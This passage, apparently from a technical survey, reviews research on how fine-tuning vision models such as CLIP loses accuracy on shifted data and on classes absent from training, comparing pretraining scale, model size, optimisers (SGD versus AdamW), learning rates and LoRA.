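| Fine-tuned | 81.3% / 3.5% | 88.3% / 22.4% | 86.4% / 39.1% |
| With average-gap constant | 80.3% / 30.5% | 87.7% / 44.9% | 85.3% / 48.2% |
| With mock-split constant | 60.1% / 54.0% | 82.3% / 63.1% | 47.1% / 67.8% |
| With best constant from test data | 73.6% / 47.6% | 79.1% / 66.9% | 75.6% / 62.8% |
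| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4% / 69.8% | 81.2% / 82.9% | 79.8% / 81.3% |

Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles. On the ImageNet variants, the average-gap constant raised absent-class accuracy above its pretrained level and lowered accuracy on the fine-tuning classes by 1 pp. For CLIP, it recovered only half of the lost accuracy, and the mock-split constant overcorrected, reducing overall accuracy from the uncorrected model's 62.8% to 57.4%. The last row shows that even the best constant works less well than training on images of the absent classes.

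The clearest example with CLIP is EuroSAT, which has ten land-use classes. After fine-tuning on five of them, accuracy on the other five fell from 20.3% to 1.2% when the model chose among all ten, but rose from 32.9% to 47.5% when it chose among only those five. The features did not improve on every dataset. When each image was assigned to the class with the nearest average features, accuracy on classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 92.1% to 88.5% on Flowers102, a set of flower species, and by 1.2 percentage points on SUN397, a set of scenes.

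Mai and colleagues found that freezing the head did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, even though it keeps the weights for the absent classes from changing. On Office-Home, it left the features of the absent classes worse than the pretrained ones (69.5% by nearest average, compared with 73.7%). They argue that training still favours lower scores for the absent classes, and with the head frozen, only changes to the features can lower them.

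### How good features for absent classes fit with a negative ΔLP

These results seem to contradict those of Mukhoti and colleagues, whose probes lost accuracy after almost every kind of fine-tuning. A calibration error cannot explain that loss, because a new probe learns its own constants from labelled images and is unaffected by low scores in the old head. The correction also would not help in an ordinary zero-shot test on another task. When a model fine-tuned on satellite images classifies CIFAR-100, all 100 classes are absent from the fine-tuning data, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the prediction.

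The two sets of experiments differ mainly in how close the absent classes are to the training data. Mai and colleagues took both groups of classes from the same dataset, so a network that learned to read sketches of dogs could use much of that knowledge for sketches of cats. Their analysis of a linear feature extractor shows why this works. One training step changes the features $z$ of a new image $x$ by

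$$\Delta z = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i^\top x)\,\nabla_{z_i}\ell$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of training images in the batch, $x_i$ one of those images and $\nabla_{z_i}\ell$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its features. The features of the new image therefore move mostly as those of the most similar training images do. For a sketch of an absent class, these are other sketches, and the movement that helps them is likely to help it too. When the new image is a car and the training images are house numbers, the car's features still move if the inner products are not zero, but nothing makes that movement useful for recognising cars.

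Results from both teams agree with this reading. When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned only on sketches of animals, leaving out objects such as trucks and televisions, the benefits shrank but did not disappear. Some of the few gains Mukhoti and colleagues found were between closely related tasks, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. The teams also used different optimisers. Mai and colleagues mostly used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and found adaptive optimisers such as Adam could do noticeable damage at poorly chosen settings. Mukhoti and colleagues used AdamW, which is also adaptive. No experiment has yet separated the effect of the optimiser from that of the tasks.

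When a fine-tuned model fails on an old class, it is useful to test it with only the classes missing from the fine-tuning data as options. If accuracy recovers, adding a constant to the scores of those classes may be enough. If accuracy does not recover but a probe trained on new labels does well, the features are good and the task needs a new head. If the probe also does worse than one trained on the pretrained features, the feature extractor has lost information, and no change to the head will fully repair that.

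### Fine-tuning on broad captions

All the fine-tuning so far used a fixed list of classes. If narrow data cause much of the damage, fine-tuning on varied images with captions, as in CLIP's own pretraining, should do less harm. *CLIP-FMoE* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes one such case as the baseline for a new method. The baseline is CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model, fine-tuned on CC3M, a collection of about three million web images. Each image had its original caption and several more detailed ones written by LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. The training loss was contrastive, as in pretraining.

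Tran and colleagues found that average zero-shot accuracy over 11 datasets fell from 69.6% to 66.1%. The losses were largest on fine-grained tasks, at 9.6 percentage points on flower species and 8.8 points on car models. ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.7 points, but accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the scenes of SUN397 and by 2.6 points on EuroSAT. The average score for matching images with captions also rose, from 74.0% to 81.6%.

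The pattern suggests that fine-tuning on even broad data preserves mainly the distinctions that appear in the data. A generated caption may well describe a flower's colour and setting without naming the species, so training on such captions does little to help the model keep matching species names to the right images. Tran and colleagues make a related point when they describe the original web captions as a source of keyword knowledge worth preserving.

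The small loss is limited evidence for the value of breadth, because training fewer weights may itself have limited the damage. The baseline trained only some layers in the second half of each encoder, 64.5 million of the model's 427.6 million weights. It also trained the text encoder, so the text features for the names could change along with the image features. Without linear probes on the flowers, the results cannot show whether the model lost the features that separate the species or only the match between those features and the species names.

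## Whether larger models and larger pretraining sets protect against the losses

Larger models usually forget less than smaller ones pretrained on the same data. Larger pretraining sets have helped in some experiments, but on the ImageNet-RIB benchmark, the models with the most pretraining data lost the most accuracy. Most of that loss disappeared with a different optimiser and learning rate, so a large pretraining set alone does not cause it.

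### ImageNet-RIB

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024, revised October 2026) built the benchmark in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* from eight variants of ImageNet. Five are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The other three are altered copies of ImageNet's validation photographs. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing make the photographs look like cartoons and drawings, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions.

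The team fine-tunes a model on one variant, tests it on the other seven, and repeats this until every variant has served as the fine-tuning set. The score for fine-tuning on variant $i$ is

$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}\big)$$

where $A_i^{(j)}$ is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on variant $j$ and $A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the pretrained model's. The benchmark's main result is the average of the eight scores. It combines the two losses to some extent, because ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R contain only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A model fine-tuned on either one then faces both new image styles and classes absent from its fine-tuning data.

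The main comparison uses ViT-B/16 models with different pretraining sets. ImageNet-1K is the standard ImageNet dataset, ImageNet-21K has about 14 million labelled images, and LAION-2B has two billion images with captions from the web. AugReg is a training recipe with extra image alterations and regularisation. The last stage of every model's pretraining used ImageNet-1K, so each model already had a trained head for the 1,000 classes. Fine-tuning ran for ten epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a learning rate of 0.001. Changes are in percentage points.

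| Pretraining data | Accuracy before | Change, full fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Change, LP-FT | Change, linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% | +2.3 | +0.7 |
| ImageNet-21K | 50.1% | −0.1 | 50.0% | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% | −36.9 | −2.0 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% | −37.1 | −2.0 |

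The LAION-2B model started almost 19 percentage points above the ImageNet-1K model and finished more than 20 points below it. Three repeats with different random seeds gave almost identical averages, so chance does not explain the result.

The table does not isolate the effect of pretraining set size, however. The results of the two ImageNet-21K models differ by 5.4 pp even though their images came from the same source, so the training recipe matters too. LAION-2B has five times as many images as OpenAI's set, but the loss is the same. The large jump comes between 14 million and 400 million images, where the pretraining also switches from class labels to captions.

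A series of CLIP models keeps the captions and the architecture, ViT-B/32, fixed. These models skipped the ImageNet-1K stage and used zero-shot classifiers.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy before | Change, full fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | 38.6% | −7.3 | 31.3% |
| LAION-400M | 42.6% | −23.8 | 18.8% |
| LAION-2B | 48.7% | −33.0 | 15.7% |

This is better evidence that the loss grows with the pretraining set, but it is not a controlled experiment. The models are public checkpoints, and the LAION-100M one comes from a separate research project, so their training may differ in other ways. The LAION-100M model also has a starting accuracy of 44.5% on ImageNet-Drawing, which is identical to its ImageNet-V2 figure and far above the LAION-2B model's 33.2%. If that is a copying error, the LAION-100M model's true starting average is probably a point or two lower.

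Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned these models on Stanford Cars and then measured their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The LAION-100M model fell from 52.5% to 43.9%, keeping 84% of its original accuracy. The LAION-2B model fell from 66.6% to 6.8%, keeping only 10%. Here too, the model with the larger pretraining set lost more of its zero-shot breadth. The test did not include linear probes, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from misalignment with the text embeddings.

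### Checks on the collapse

One possible cause is the unusual fine-tuning data, since several variants contain drawings or only some of the classes. To test this, the team fine-tuned on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 ordinary photographs covering all 1,000 classes. On the five variants that do not reuse those photographs, the LAION-2B model still lost 26.1 pp on average, while the ImageNet-1K model gained 3.5 pp. Missing classes and artistic styles therefore cannot explain that difference.

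The number of fine-tuning images matters much more. Fine-tuning a LAION-2B CLIP model on only a few ImageNet images per class sharply reduced its accuracy on the variants and on ImageNet itself. Larger subsets reduced it less. By contrast, the ImageNet-pretrained classifiers gradually lost accuracy on shifted data as the fine-tuning set grew. The CLIP result helps reconcile the benchmark with the experiment of Wortsman and colleagues, whose CLIP model lost only 4.8 pp on shifted data after fine-tuning on more than a million ImageNet photographs.

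Fast overfitting does not explain the collapse either. The OpenAI and LAION-2B models fitted the fine-tuning images more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model, yet their accuracy on the other variants dropped early in training.

The optimiser made the largest difference. With AdamW, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model's loss shrank from 38.1 to 4.8 pp. The OpenAI model lost 5.7 pp, and two ImageNet-pretrained models changed by +1.7 and −2.2 pp. All four still fitted at least 97% of their fine-tuning images. The web-pretrained models still lost the most, though OpenAI's now lost slightly more than LAION-2B's.

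The ranking by final accuracy changed completely. Subtracting 4.8 pp from the LAION-2B model's starting average leaves about 57%, compared with about 44% for the ImageNet-1K model. Among three ViT-B/16 CLIP models with zero-shot classifiers, LAION-2B again lost the most under AdamW, but the loss was only 2.6 pp and it still finished with the highest accuracy. LAION-2B is therefore the best choice for accuracy after fine-tuning under these settings, but a poor one under the benchmark's SGD settings.

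AdamW does not prevent large losses at every learning rate. At 0.001, all four models with ImageNet heads lost at least 30 pp, including those pretrained only on ImageNet. With SGD, the LAION-2B model still lost well over 5.5 pp once it had fitted the fine-tuning data, even at learning rates as low as 0.00005.

Using different optimisers for pretraining and fine-tuning may be part of the reason. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, found that fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/16 model with SGD left it 8.1 percentage points less accurate on out-of-distribution data than fine-tuning it with AdamW. They traced the gap to very large gradients in the first layer of networks pretrained with AdamW. But other vision transformers have the same problem, so the mismatch alone does not explain why the ImageNet-pretrained ones did not collapse.

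Hwang and colleagues looked for the damage in a different layer, comparing features before and after fine-tuning with CKA, the similarity measure that Xia used to predict forgetting. The web-pretrained models changed more than the others, especially in the earlier layers, and one layer in the sixth of the network's 12 blocks stood out. Freezing that layer during fine-tuning worsened the LAION-2B result from −38.1 to −50.1 pp. A large change in a layer therefore does not show that the layer caused the loss.

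### What the collapse implies for feature distortion

A badly fitting head cannot be the main cause of the LAION-2B model's collapse. In the linear theory of feature distortion, the damage begins with such a head, so LP-FT should help a great deal, but it reduced the model's loss by only 1 pp. Even ordinary full fine-tuning started from a head that had already learned the 1,000 classes on more than a million photographs.

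The same model lost only 2.0 pp under linear probing, which leaves the features frozen, so changing the features does the damage. But something other than the starting head makes that change so destructive.

Ren and colleagues' account, in which the errors left after probing cause the features to change, does not easily explain these results. Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model was 85.5% accurate on the ImageNet validation photographs and the ImageNet-1K model 79.2%. The ImageNet-1K model had more mistakes to correct, yet fine-tuning improved its accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy is only a rough guide to the error in the predicted probabilities, but the difference in accuracy is the opposite of what this explanation would require.

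The size of the optimiser's steps is a more promising explanation. The linear theory assumes vanishingly small steps, so it does not cover damage from steps that are too large for a particular network. The improvement under AdamW suggests that such steps caused much of the collapse. LP-FT normally protects against this by fine-tuning gently after the probe, but it lacked that protection here if its second stage used the benchmark's standard learning rate of 0.001. These results therefore show limits to what a good starting head can do, but they do not refute the distortion account for well-chosen settings.

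### Larger models

Mukhoti and colleagues found less forgetting in larger models from several families. They fine-tuned each model on ImageNet with the same gentle AdamW settings as in their ten-task experiments, then averaged ΔLP over five other tasks: textures, traffic signs, house numbers and two sets of satellite images. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Pretrained model | Pretraining images | Network | ΔLP, full fine-tuning | ΔLP, LP-FT |
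|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | ResNet-50 | −4.01 | −3.40 |
| CLIP | 400 million | ViT-B/32 | −3.02 | −2.17 |
| CLIP | 400 million | ViT-B/16 | −2.92 | −1.73 |
| CLIP | 400 million | ViT-L/14 | −2.33 | −1.52 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | ViT-B/14 | −2.71 | −1.86 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | ViT-L/14 | −1.92 | −1.40 |
| FLAVA | 70 million | ViT-B/16 | −3.94 | −3.04 |
| MAE | 1.3 million | ViT-B/16 | −5.10 | −4.36 |
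| MAE | 1.3 million | ViT-L/16 | −4.26 | −3.59 |

FLAVA, like CLIP, learns from images and text. DINOv2 and MAE learn from images alone, MAE by reconstructing hidden patches. In the network names, L marks a larger transformer than B, and the final number is the width of an image patch in pixels.

The MAE and DINOv2 pairs come closest to varying only model size, since each pair shares its data, objective and patch width. In both pairs, the larger network forgot about 0.8 pp less. CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 also differ in patch width, but that probably matters little, because going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 reduced the loss by only 0.1 pp. Going from the ResNet to a transformer changes the architecture, so that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

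Comparisons between model families vary both the pretraining data and the objective. CLIP forgot less than MAE with the same ViT-B/16 network, even though it was pretrained on about 300 times as many images. This is the reverse of the pattern in ImageNet-RIB. CLIP started with a zero-shot head and MAE with a random one, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap was slightly larger under LP-FT, when both started from trained heads. Mukhoti and colleagues leave open whether the data, the objective or something else explains the gap.

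Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, ran a more controlled test of size. They pretrained three vision transformers on ImageNet-21K with the same recipe. Each model then learned five CIFAR-10 classes, followed by the other five, with a separate head for each set. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the first five classes while the model learned the other five. The smallest transformer, with 5.7 million weights, lost about 6.5%, and the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%.

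They tried several learning rates for task B and compared the best accuracy on task A that each model could keep at a given accuracy on task B, to guard against a learning rate that happened to suit one model size. Larger models also did better on sequences of flowers, birds, cars and house numbers, although the rate of improvement varied widely and the transformer trends are based on only three sizes. Unlike ΔLP and zero-shot retention, this measure tests a task that the model had learned by fine-tuning, and it uses the old head.

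In this study, larger models forgot less only if they had been pretrained. ResNets trained from random weights forgot more than pretrained ones, even when the pretrained models trained for less time on task A to equalise starting accuracy. Making the randomly initialised networks larger brought no clear benefit. However, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that larger robot-control models forgot less even when trained from scratch.

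To explain the benefit, Ramasesh and colleagues measured how much the features of different classes overlap:

$$S_{AB} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{AB}^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{AA}\Sigma_{AA}^\top)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_{BB}\Sigma_{BB}^\top)}}$$

Here $\Sigma_{AB}$ contains the inner product of every feature vector from class $A$ with every one from class $B$. The overlap is zero if the two classes' vectors are at right angles. Between classes from different tasks, it averaged 0.907 in a ResNet-101 trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained one, and among pretrained models it fell as size increased. Less overlap should mean less interference, by the same reasoning as in Mai and colleagues' analysis of a linear feature extractor. But the evidence is correlational, since no experiment here changed the overlap alone.

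ImageNet-RIB gives weaker support for the idea that larger models lose less. For models pretrained on ImageNet-21K with AugReg, full fine-tuning changed accuracy by an average of −2.3 pp for ViT-S/16, −5.5 pp for ViT-B/16 and −2.1 pp for ViT-L/16. These changes show no trend with model size. The largest model still had the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, about 62%, because its accuracy was much higher to begin with.

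Most results from language models also favour larger models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found less forgetting in larger models after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. But *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites earlier work in which forgetting increased as models grew from one billion to seven billion weights.

### More pretraining images

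Ramasesh and colleagues also varied the pretraining data while keeping the network fixed. Pretraining a small vision transformer on larger fractions of ImageNet-21K reduced its forgetting on the CIFAR-10 sequence, but with quickly diminishing returns. Pretraining on one-sixteenth of the dataset, under a million images, already limited the loss to about 3%.

The closest equivalent for OOD accuracy is *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, by Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned networks on iWildCam, a collection of photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic wildlife cameras. The ID test images come from the same cameras as the training images but on different days, and the OOD images come from other cameras. They compared effective robustness by fitting a separate line for each pretraining set and checking which lines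 were higher.

Reducing the number of ImageNet pretraining images lowered the line. With 25,000 images the networks were still clearly more robust than networks trained from scratch, and with 5,000 the advantage was gone. Most other properties of the data mattered less:

| Change to the pretraining data | Effect on robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 232 broad classes in place of 1,000 | Slightly lower |
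| 5 very broad classes in place of 1,000 | Lower, but still above training from scratch |
| Only objects, or only animals | About the same for both |
| More classes with fewer images in each, same total | No difference |
| Photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist) in place of ImageNet | About the same |
| Computer-generated fractals in place of photographs | Much lower, but above training from scratch |

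Pretraining on objects worked as well as pretraining on animals, even though the task was to identify animals. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that a varied set of classes teaches a network to ignore irrelevant changes in an image, whatever the classes are.

The benefit of more data did not continue to web scale. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million to 400 million image-text pairs had the same effective robustness as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. They did not show the collapse seen in ImageNet-RIB, but these runs used AdamW and a fine-tuning set of almost 130,000 images, both of which make a collapse less likely.

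Effective robustness after fine-tuning does not measure the loss from fine-tuning, because it does not compare each model with its own pretrained version. The result also depends on the task. On FMoW satellite images and most pairs of DomainNet styles, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch fell on the same line, so pretraining gave no extra robustness that a larger pretraining set could increase.

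The effect of the pretraining objective is harder to isolate. CLIP models pretrained on about 12 million and 15 million pairs lost only 7.1 and 2.6 pp in ImageNet-RIB, so learning from captions does not cause a collapse by itself. However, their starting averages were only 21.4% and 15.3%, which left them less accuracy to lose. The benchmark's supervised models were pretrained on at most 14 million images, so it cannot show whether labelled pretraining on hundreds of millions of images would lead to a collapse. Testing DINOv2 on the benchmark would help, because it learned from 142 million images without captions.

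### Longer pretraining and sensitivity to weight changes

Larger datasets often come with longer pretraining, which can make a language model's weights more sensitive to changes. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, pretrained small models on increasing amounts of text, then either added random noise of a fixed size to their weights or fine-tuned them at a fixed learning rate. Both changes did more damage to models pretrained on more text.

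In a model with one billion weights, this fragility eventually outweighed the benefit of more text. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A seven-billion-weight model showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the link with fragility, because language models forgot less when their pretraining favoured weights that could change slightly while the loss stayed low, even though their pretraining loss was no better.

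Fragile weights would explain why the web-pretrained models in ImageNet-RIB collapsed under SGD but lost much less under AdamW with small steps. The direct evidence from vision is against this explanation, since Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting only decreased as pretraining on ImageNet-21K continued. But their longest run may have been too short for fragility to outweigh the benefit of more pretraining. Adding noise of equal size to the weights of the LAION-100M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B models would test the explanation without fine-tuning.

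## How learning rate, optimiser and training length change the losses

The learning rate used to fine-tune CLIP can affect accuracy on shifted images much more than accuracy on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet at different learning rates, using AdamW and a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the rate during training. After 10 epochs, rates of $3\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 percentage points apart, but accuracy under distribution shift was up to 8 percentage points lower with the higher rate.

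Raising the learning rate over a wider range, from $10^{-7}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$, produced a larger trade-off, with a gain of 5 pp on ImageNet and a loss of 8 pp under shift. Together, the two comparisons suggest that a rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ gives most of the 5 pp gain with little loss on shifted data, and that most of the damage comes at higher rates. This inference is rough because the figures are rounded and the second comparison may not use the same number of epochs. The pattern was much the same with stronger random alterations to the training images.

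### Choosing settings without seeing the shifted data

Most people choose a learning rate by training at several rates and keeping the model that does best on ID validation images. In this sweep, that procedure cannot reliably find the safer rate. Small validation sets make it even less reliable. Xia used 300 validation images for EuroSAT, so a gap of 0.3 pp is a single image. A larger set would show which rate has higher ID accuracy, but that rate could still be the wrong choice. Across the full range that Wortsman and colleagues tried, the rate with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower accuracy under shift.

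Choosing a better learning rate requires other data. If the rate is chosen on the OOD test images, accuracy on those images overstates how well the model will do elsewhere, so it is fairer to choose on one distribution shift and test on another. An agency that maps land use could choose its rate with labelled images from one continent missing from its training data, then test the model on a second. This works only if the rate affects accuracy in the same way on both shifts. ImageNet-V2 would be a poor set for choosing the rate, because full fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy there while lowering it on the four other shifted sets.

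Zero-shot breadth is easier to check, since public datasets supply labelled images for many unrelated tasks. The user can decide in advance how much loss of breadth to accept. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, set a similar limit for one of their language-model baselines, choosing the largest learning rate that lowered the average score on their validation benchmarks by less than 2 pp. The final test should use different tasks from those used to choose the learning rate.

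Without such data, a user can measure how far the model has moved from its pretrained state, but some measures are misleading. Among Xia's runs on textures (DTD) within 2 pp of the best validation accuracy, the run with the smallest weight change kept 23.0% of its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, while another kept 86.2%. Based on the learning-rate sweep, a simpler option is to set a tolerance beforehand, such as 0.5 pp below the best ID accuracy, and use the lowest learning rate that meets it. This would at least favour higher retention in Xia's EuroSAT grid, where retention under full fine-tuning fell from 55.0% to 3.7% as the rate rose.

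### SGD and AdamW

The same learning rate means different things to different optimisers. For a weight $w$ with gradient $g$, the plain SGD and AdamW updates are

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta g \qquad\text{and}\qquad w \leftarrow w-\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}+\lambda w\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, a slight pull towards zero. Suppose one weight's gradient stays at 10 and another's at 0.1. SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. AdamW moves both by about $\eta$ per step, apart from the weight decay.

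Gradients differ greatly between layers. In their study of SGD, Kumar and colleagues found very large gradients in the first layer of vision transformers, the embedding layer, which turns each patch of the image into a vector. A single SGD learning rate is therefore either too high for the embedding layer or too low for the layers above it. They fixed this by freezing the embedding layer, which holds about 0.7% of the weights in ViT-B/16, and training everything else with SGD.

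They compared the methods on seven pretrained models and five distribution shifts: Living-17, DomainNet, FMoW, a bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, and tumour slides from different hospitals. For each method, they tried six learning rates and chose one using ID validation data. The table gives average OOD accuracy.

| Pretrained model | SGD | AdamW | SGD, embedding layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
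| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.8% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 (no labels) | 68.2% | 70.7% | 71.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21K labels | 75.8% | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 73.1% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 74.6% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| Average | 72.0% | 76.0% | 76.7% |

Average ID accuracy varied much less, from 90.3% for SGD to 91.5% for AdamW. Two further experiments support the explanation. AdamW already limits large steps, and freezing the embedding layer under it raised average OOD accuracy only from 76.0% to 76.5%. Kumar and colleagues also pretrained the same ResNet twice, once with SGD and once with AdamW. Only the version pretrained with AdamW had unusually large gradients in its first layer, and fine-tuning that version with SGD gave worse OOD accuracy.

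The gap between SGD and AdamW for CLIP is less certain than the averages suggest. SGD scored 16.4 pp below AdamW on DomainNet with CLIP ViT-B/16, but the 90% confidence interval for the SGD result was ±18 pp. Without DomainNet, the average gap falls from 8.1 to 6.1 pp. SGD often did better than AdamW on Living-17, whose images resemble the pretraining data of the ImageNet models, for example by 3.7 pp with ConvNeXt.

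These experiments start from a random head and compare optimisers on shifted versions of the fine-tuning task. They don't measure how much the model can still recognise zero-shot. But they make the ImageNet-RIB collapse less surprising, since changing the optimiser and learning rate on that benchmark cut the LAION-2B model's loss from 38.1 to 4.8 percentage points. Freezing the embedding layer in those SGD runs would show how much of the collapse starts in that layer.

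Newer optimisers may reduce forgetting a little further. In *FOGO* (2026), a language model that accepts images learned ten kinds of visual question in sequence, and only the optimiser varied between runs. The new optimiser reduced total forgetting by about 10 points compared with existing ones, or roughly one point per task.

### Settings for the highest ImageNet accuracy

Gentler settings can also improve accuracy on the fine-tuning task. *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2022) started from a common recipe for fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and changed it step by step.

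| Settings, each row adding to the last | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| AdamW at $10^{-3}$ for 100 epochs | 82.3% |
| Learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ | 84.3% |
| Moving average of the weights | 84.6% |
| Layer-wise learning rates, $6\times10^{-4}$ at the top | 85.3% |
| 50 epochs | 85.2% |
| No training images that mix two photographs | 85.7% |

The largest gain came from lowering the learning rate. A rate of $10^{-5}$ went too far, at 83.8%. With layer-wise rates, each layer learns at 0.6 times the rate of the layer above it:

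$$\eta_\ell = 6\times10^{-4}\times 0.6^{\,12-\ell}$$

The top block of the 12-block network therefore learns at $6\times10^{-4}$ and the bottom block at about $2\times10^{-6}$, so the top layers can adapt to the task while the bottom layers stay close to their pretrained values.

The moving average is a second copy of the weights. Each training step updates the copy to 0.9998 times its old value plus 0.0002 times the current weights, so it roughly averages the last 5,000 steps, or eight epochs here. Averaging may also help under distribution shift. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, only methods that average weights, including a moving average, reached the best combinations of accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted data.

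A similar recipe brought the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 to 88.0%. But Dong and colleagues measured only ImageNet accuracy, not performance on shifted test sets or other tasks. They attribute their gains to changing CLIP's features as little as possible, but they did not measure the features. Their best single rates were $2\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$. In the sweep by Wortsman and colleagues, the same network did up to 8 pp worse on shifted data at $3\times10^{-5}$ than at a tenth of that rate. The two teams' settings differ in other ways, but tuning a recipe for ImageNet accuracy could easily lead to a rate that harms robustness.

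### Full fine-tuning and LoRA at equal rates

In the November 2026 experiments that compared zero-shot retention, the learning rate selected for LoRA was three to ten times the rate selected for full fine-tuning. An earlier study, *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026), avoided that difference by training CLIP ViT-B/32 with both methods at the same four rates, from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. It used five random seeds on each of EuroSAT and Pets, for 80 runs in total. The table averages over rates and seeds. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 60.2% on CIFAR-100.

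| Fine-tuning task | Method | Validation accuracy | Zero-shot accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 11.3% | 19% |
| EuroSAT | LoRA | 96.6% | 45.1% | 75% |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.9% | 8.5% | 14% |
| Pets | LoRA | 70.8% | 58.0% | 96% |

LoRA kept far more of the model's zero-shot accuracy at equal learning rates, but these averages exaggerate its advantage because some LoRA runs hardly learned the task. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ on Pets, LoRA reached only 19.1% validation accuracy. The same rate can also change the network by different amounts depending on the method. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix, and one of the two starts at zero, so a low rate changes the network very slowly.

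A fairer comparison uses runs that learned the task equally well. On Pets, with each method at its best learning rate, LoRA reached 91.9% validation accuracy and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning reached 91.2% and kept 5.0%. Most of the difference between the methods therefore remains, at least for this network and this outcome. Like the November experiments, the study has no fresh linear probes. Its zero-shot figures for Flowers102 are unusable because the pretrained model scores 0.2% on that dataset, worse than guessing.

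### Longer and shorter training

Two of Xia's results suggest that longer training reduces retention, the zero-shot accuracy that remains after fine-tuning. Both come from fully fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on EuroSAT satellite images with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. In the November experiments, six epochs on 1,600 images, or 300 weight updates, gave 97.2% accuracy and 41.2% retention. In the matched-rate study, 20 epochs gave 99.3% accuracy and about 21% retention. The second run probably also used many more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of epochs.

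Training for too many epochs can lower even in-distribution accuracy. In the 100-epoch runs of Dong and colleagues, CLIP reached its best ImageNet accuracy before epoch 50 and then began to overfit.

A little fine-tuning on one image dataset can improve a model's accuracy on others before further training reduces it. Zhai (2024), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tracked LLaVA during fine-tuning on an image dataset. Its accuracy on other image datasets first rose, then fell as it began to give made-up answers, even when the image encoder stayed frozen. Andreassen and colleagues observed a similarly timed rise and fall in the effective robustness of image classifiers.

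Even short training can reduce accuracy, however. In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training CLIP models with a contrastive loss on web images and captions. ImageNet accuracy dropped sharply in the first epoch, and further epochs did little to recover it. The drop occurred even when they reused the pretraining data, so a change in data cannot be the whole cause.

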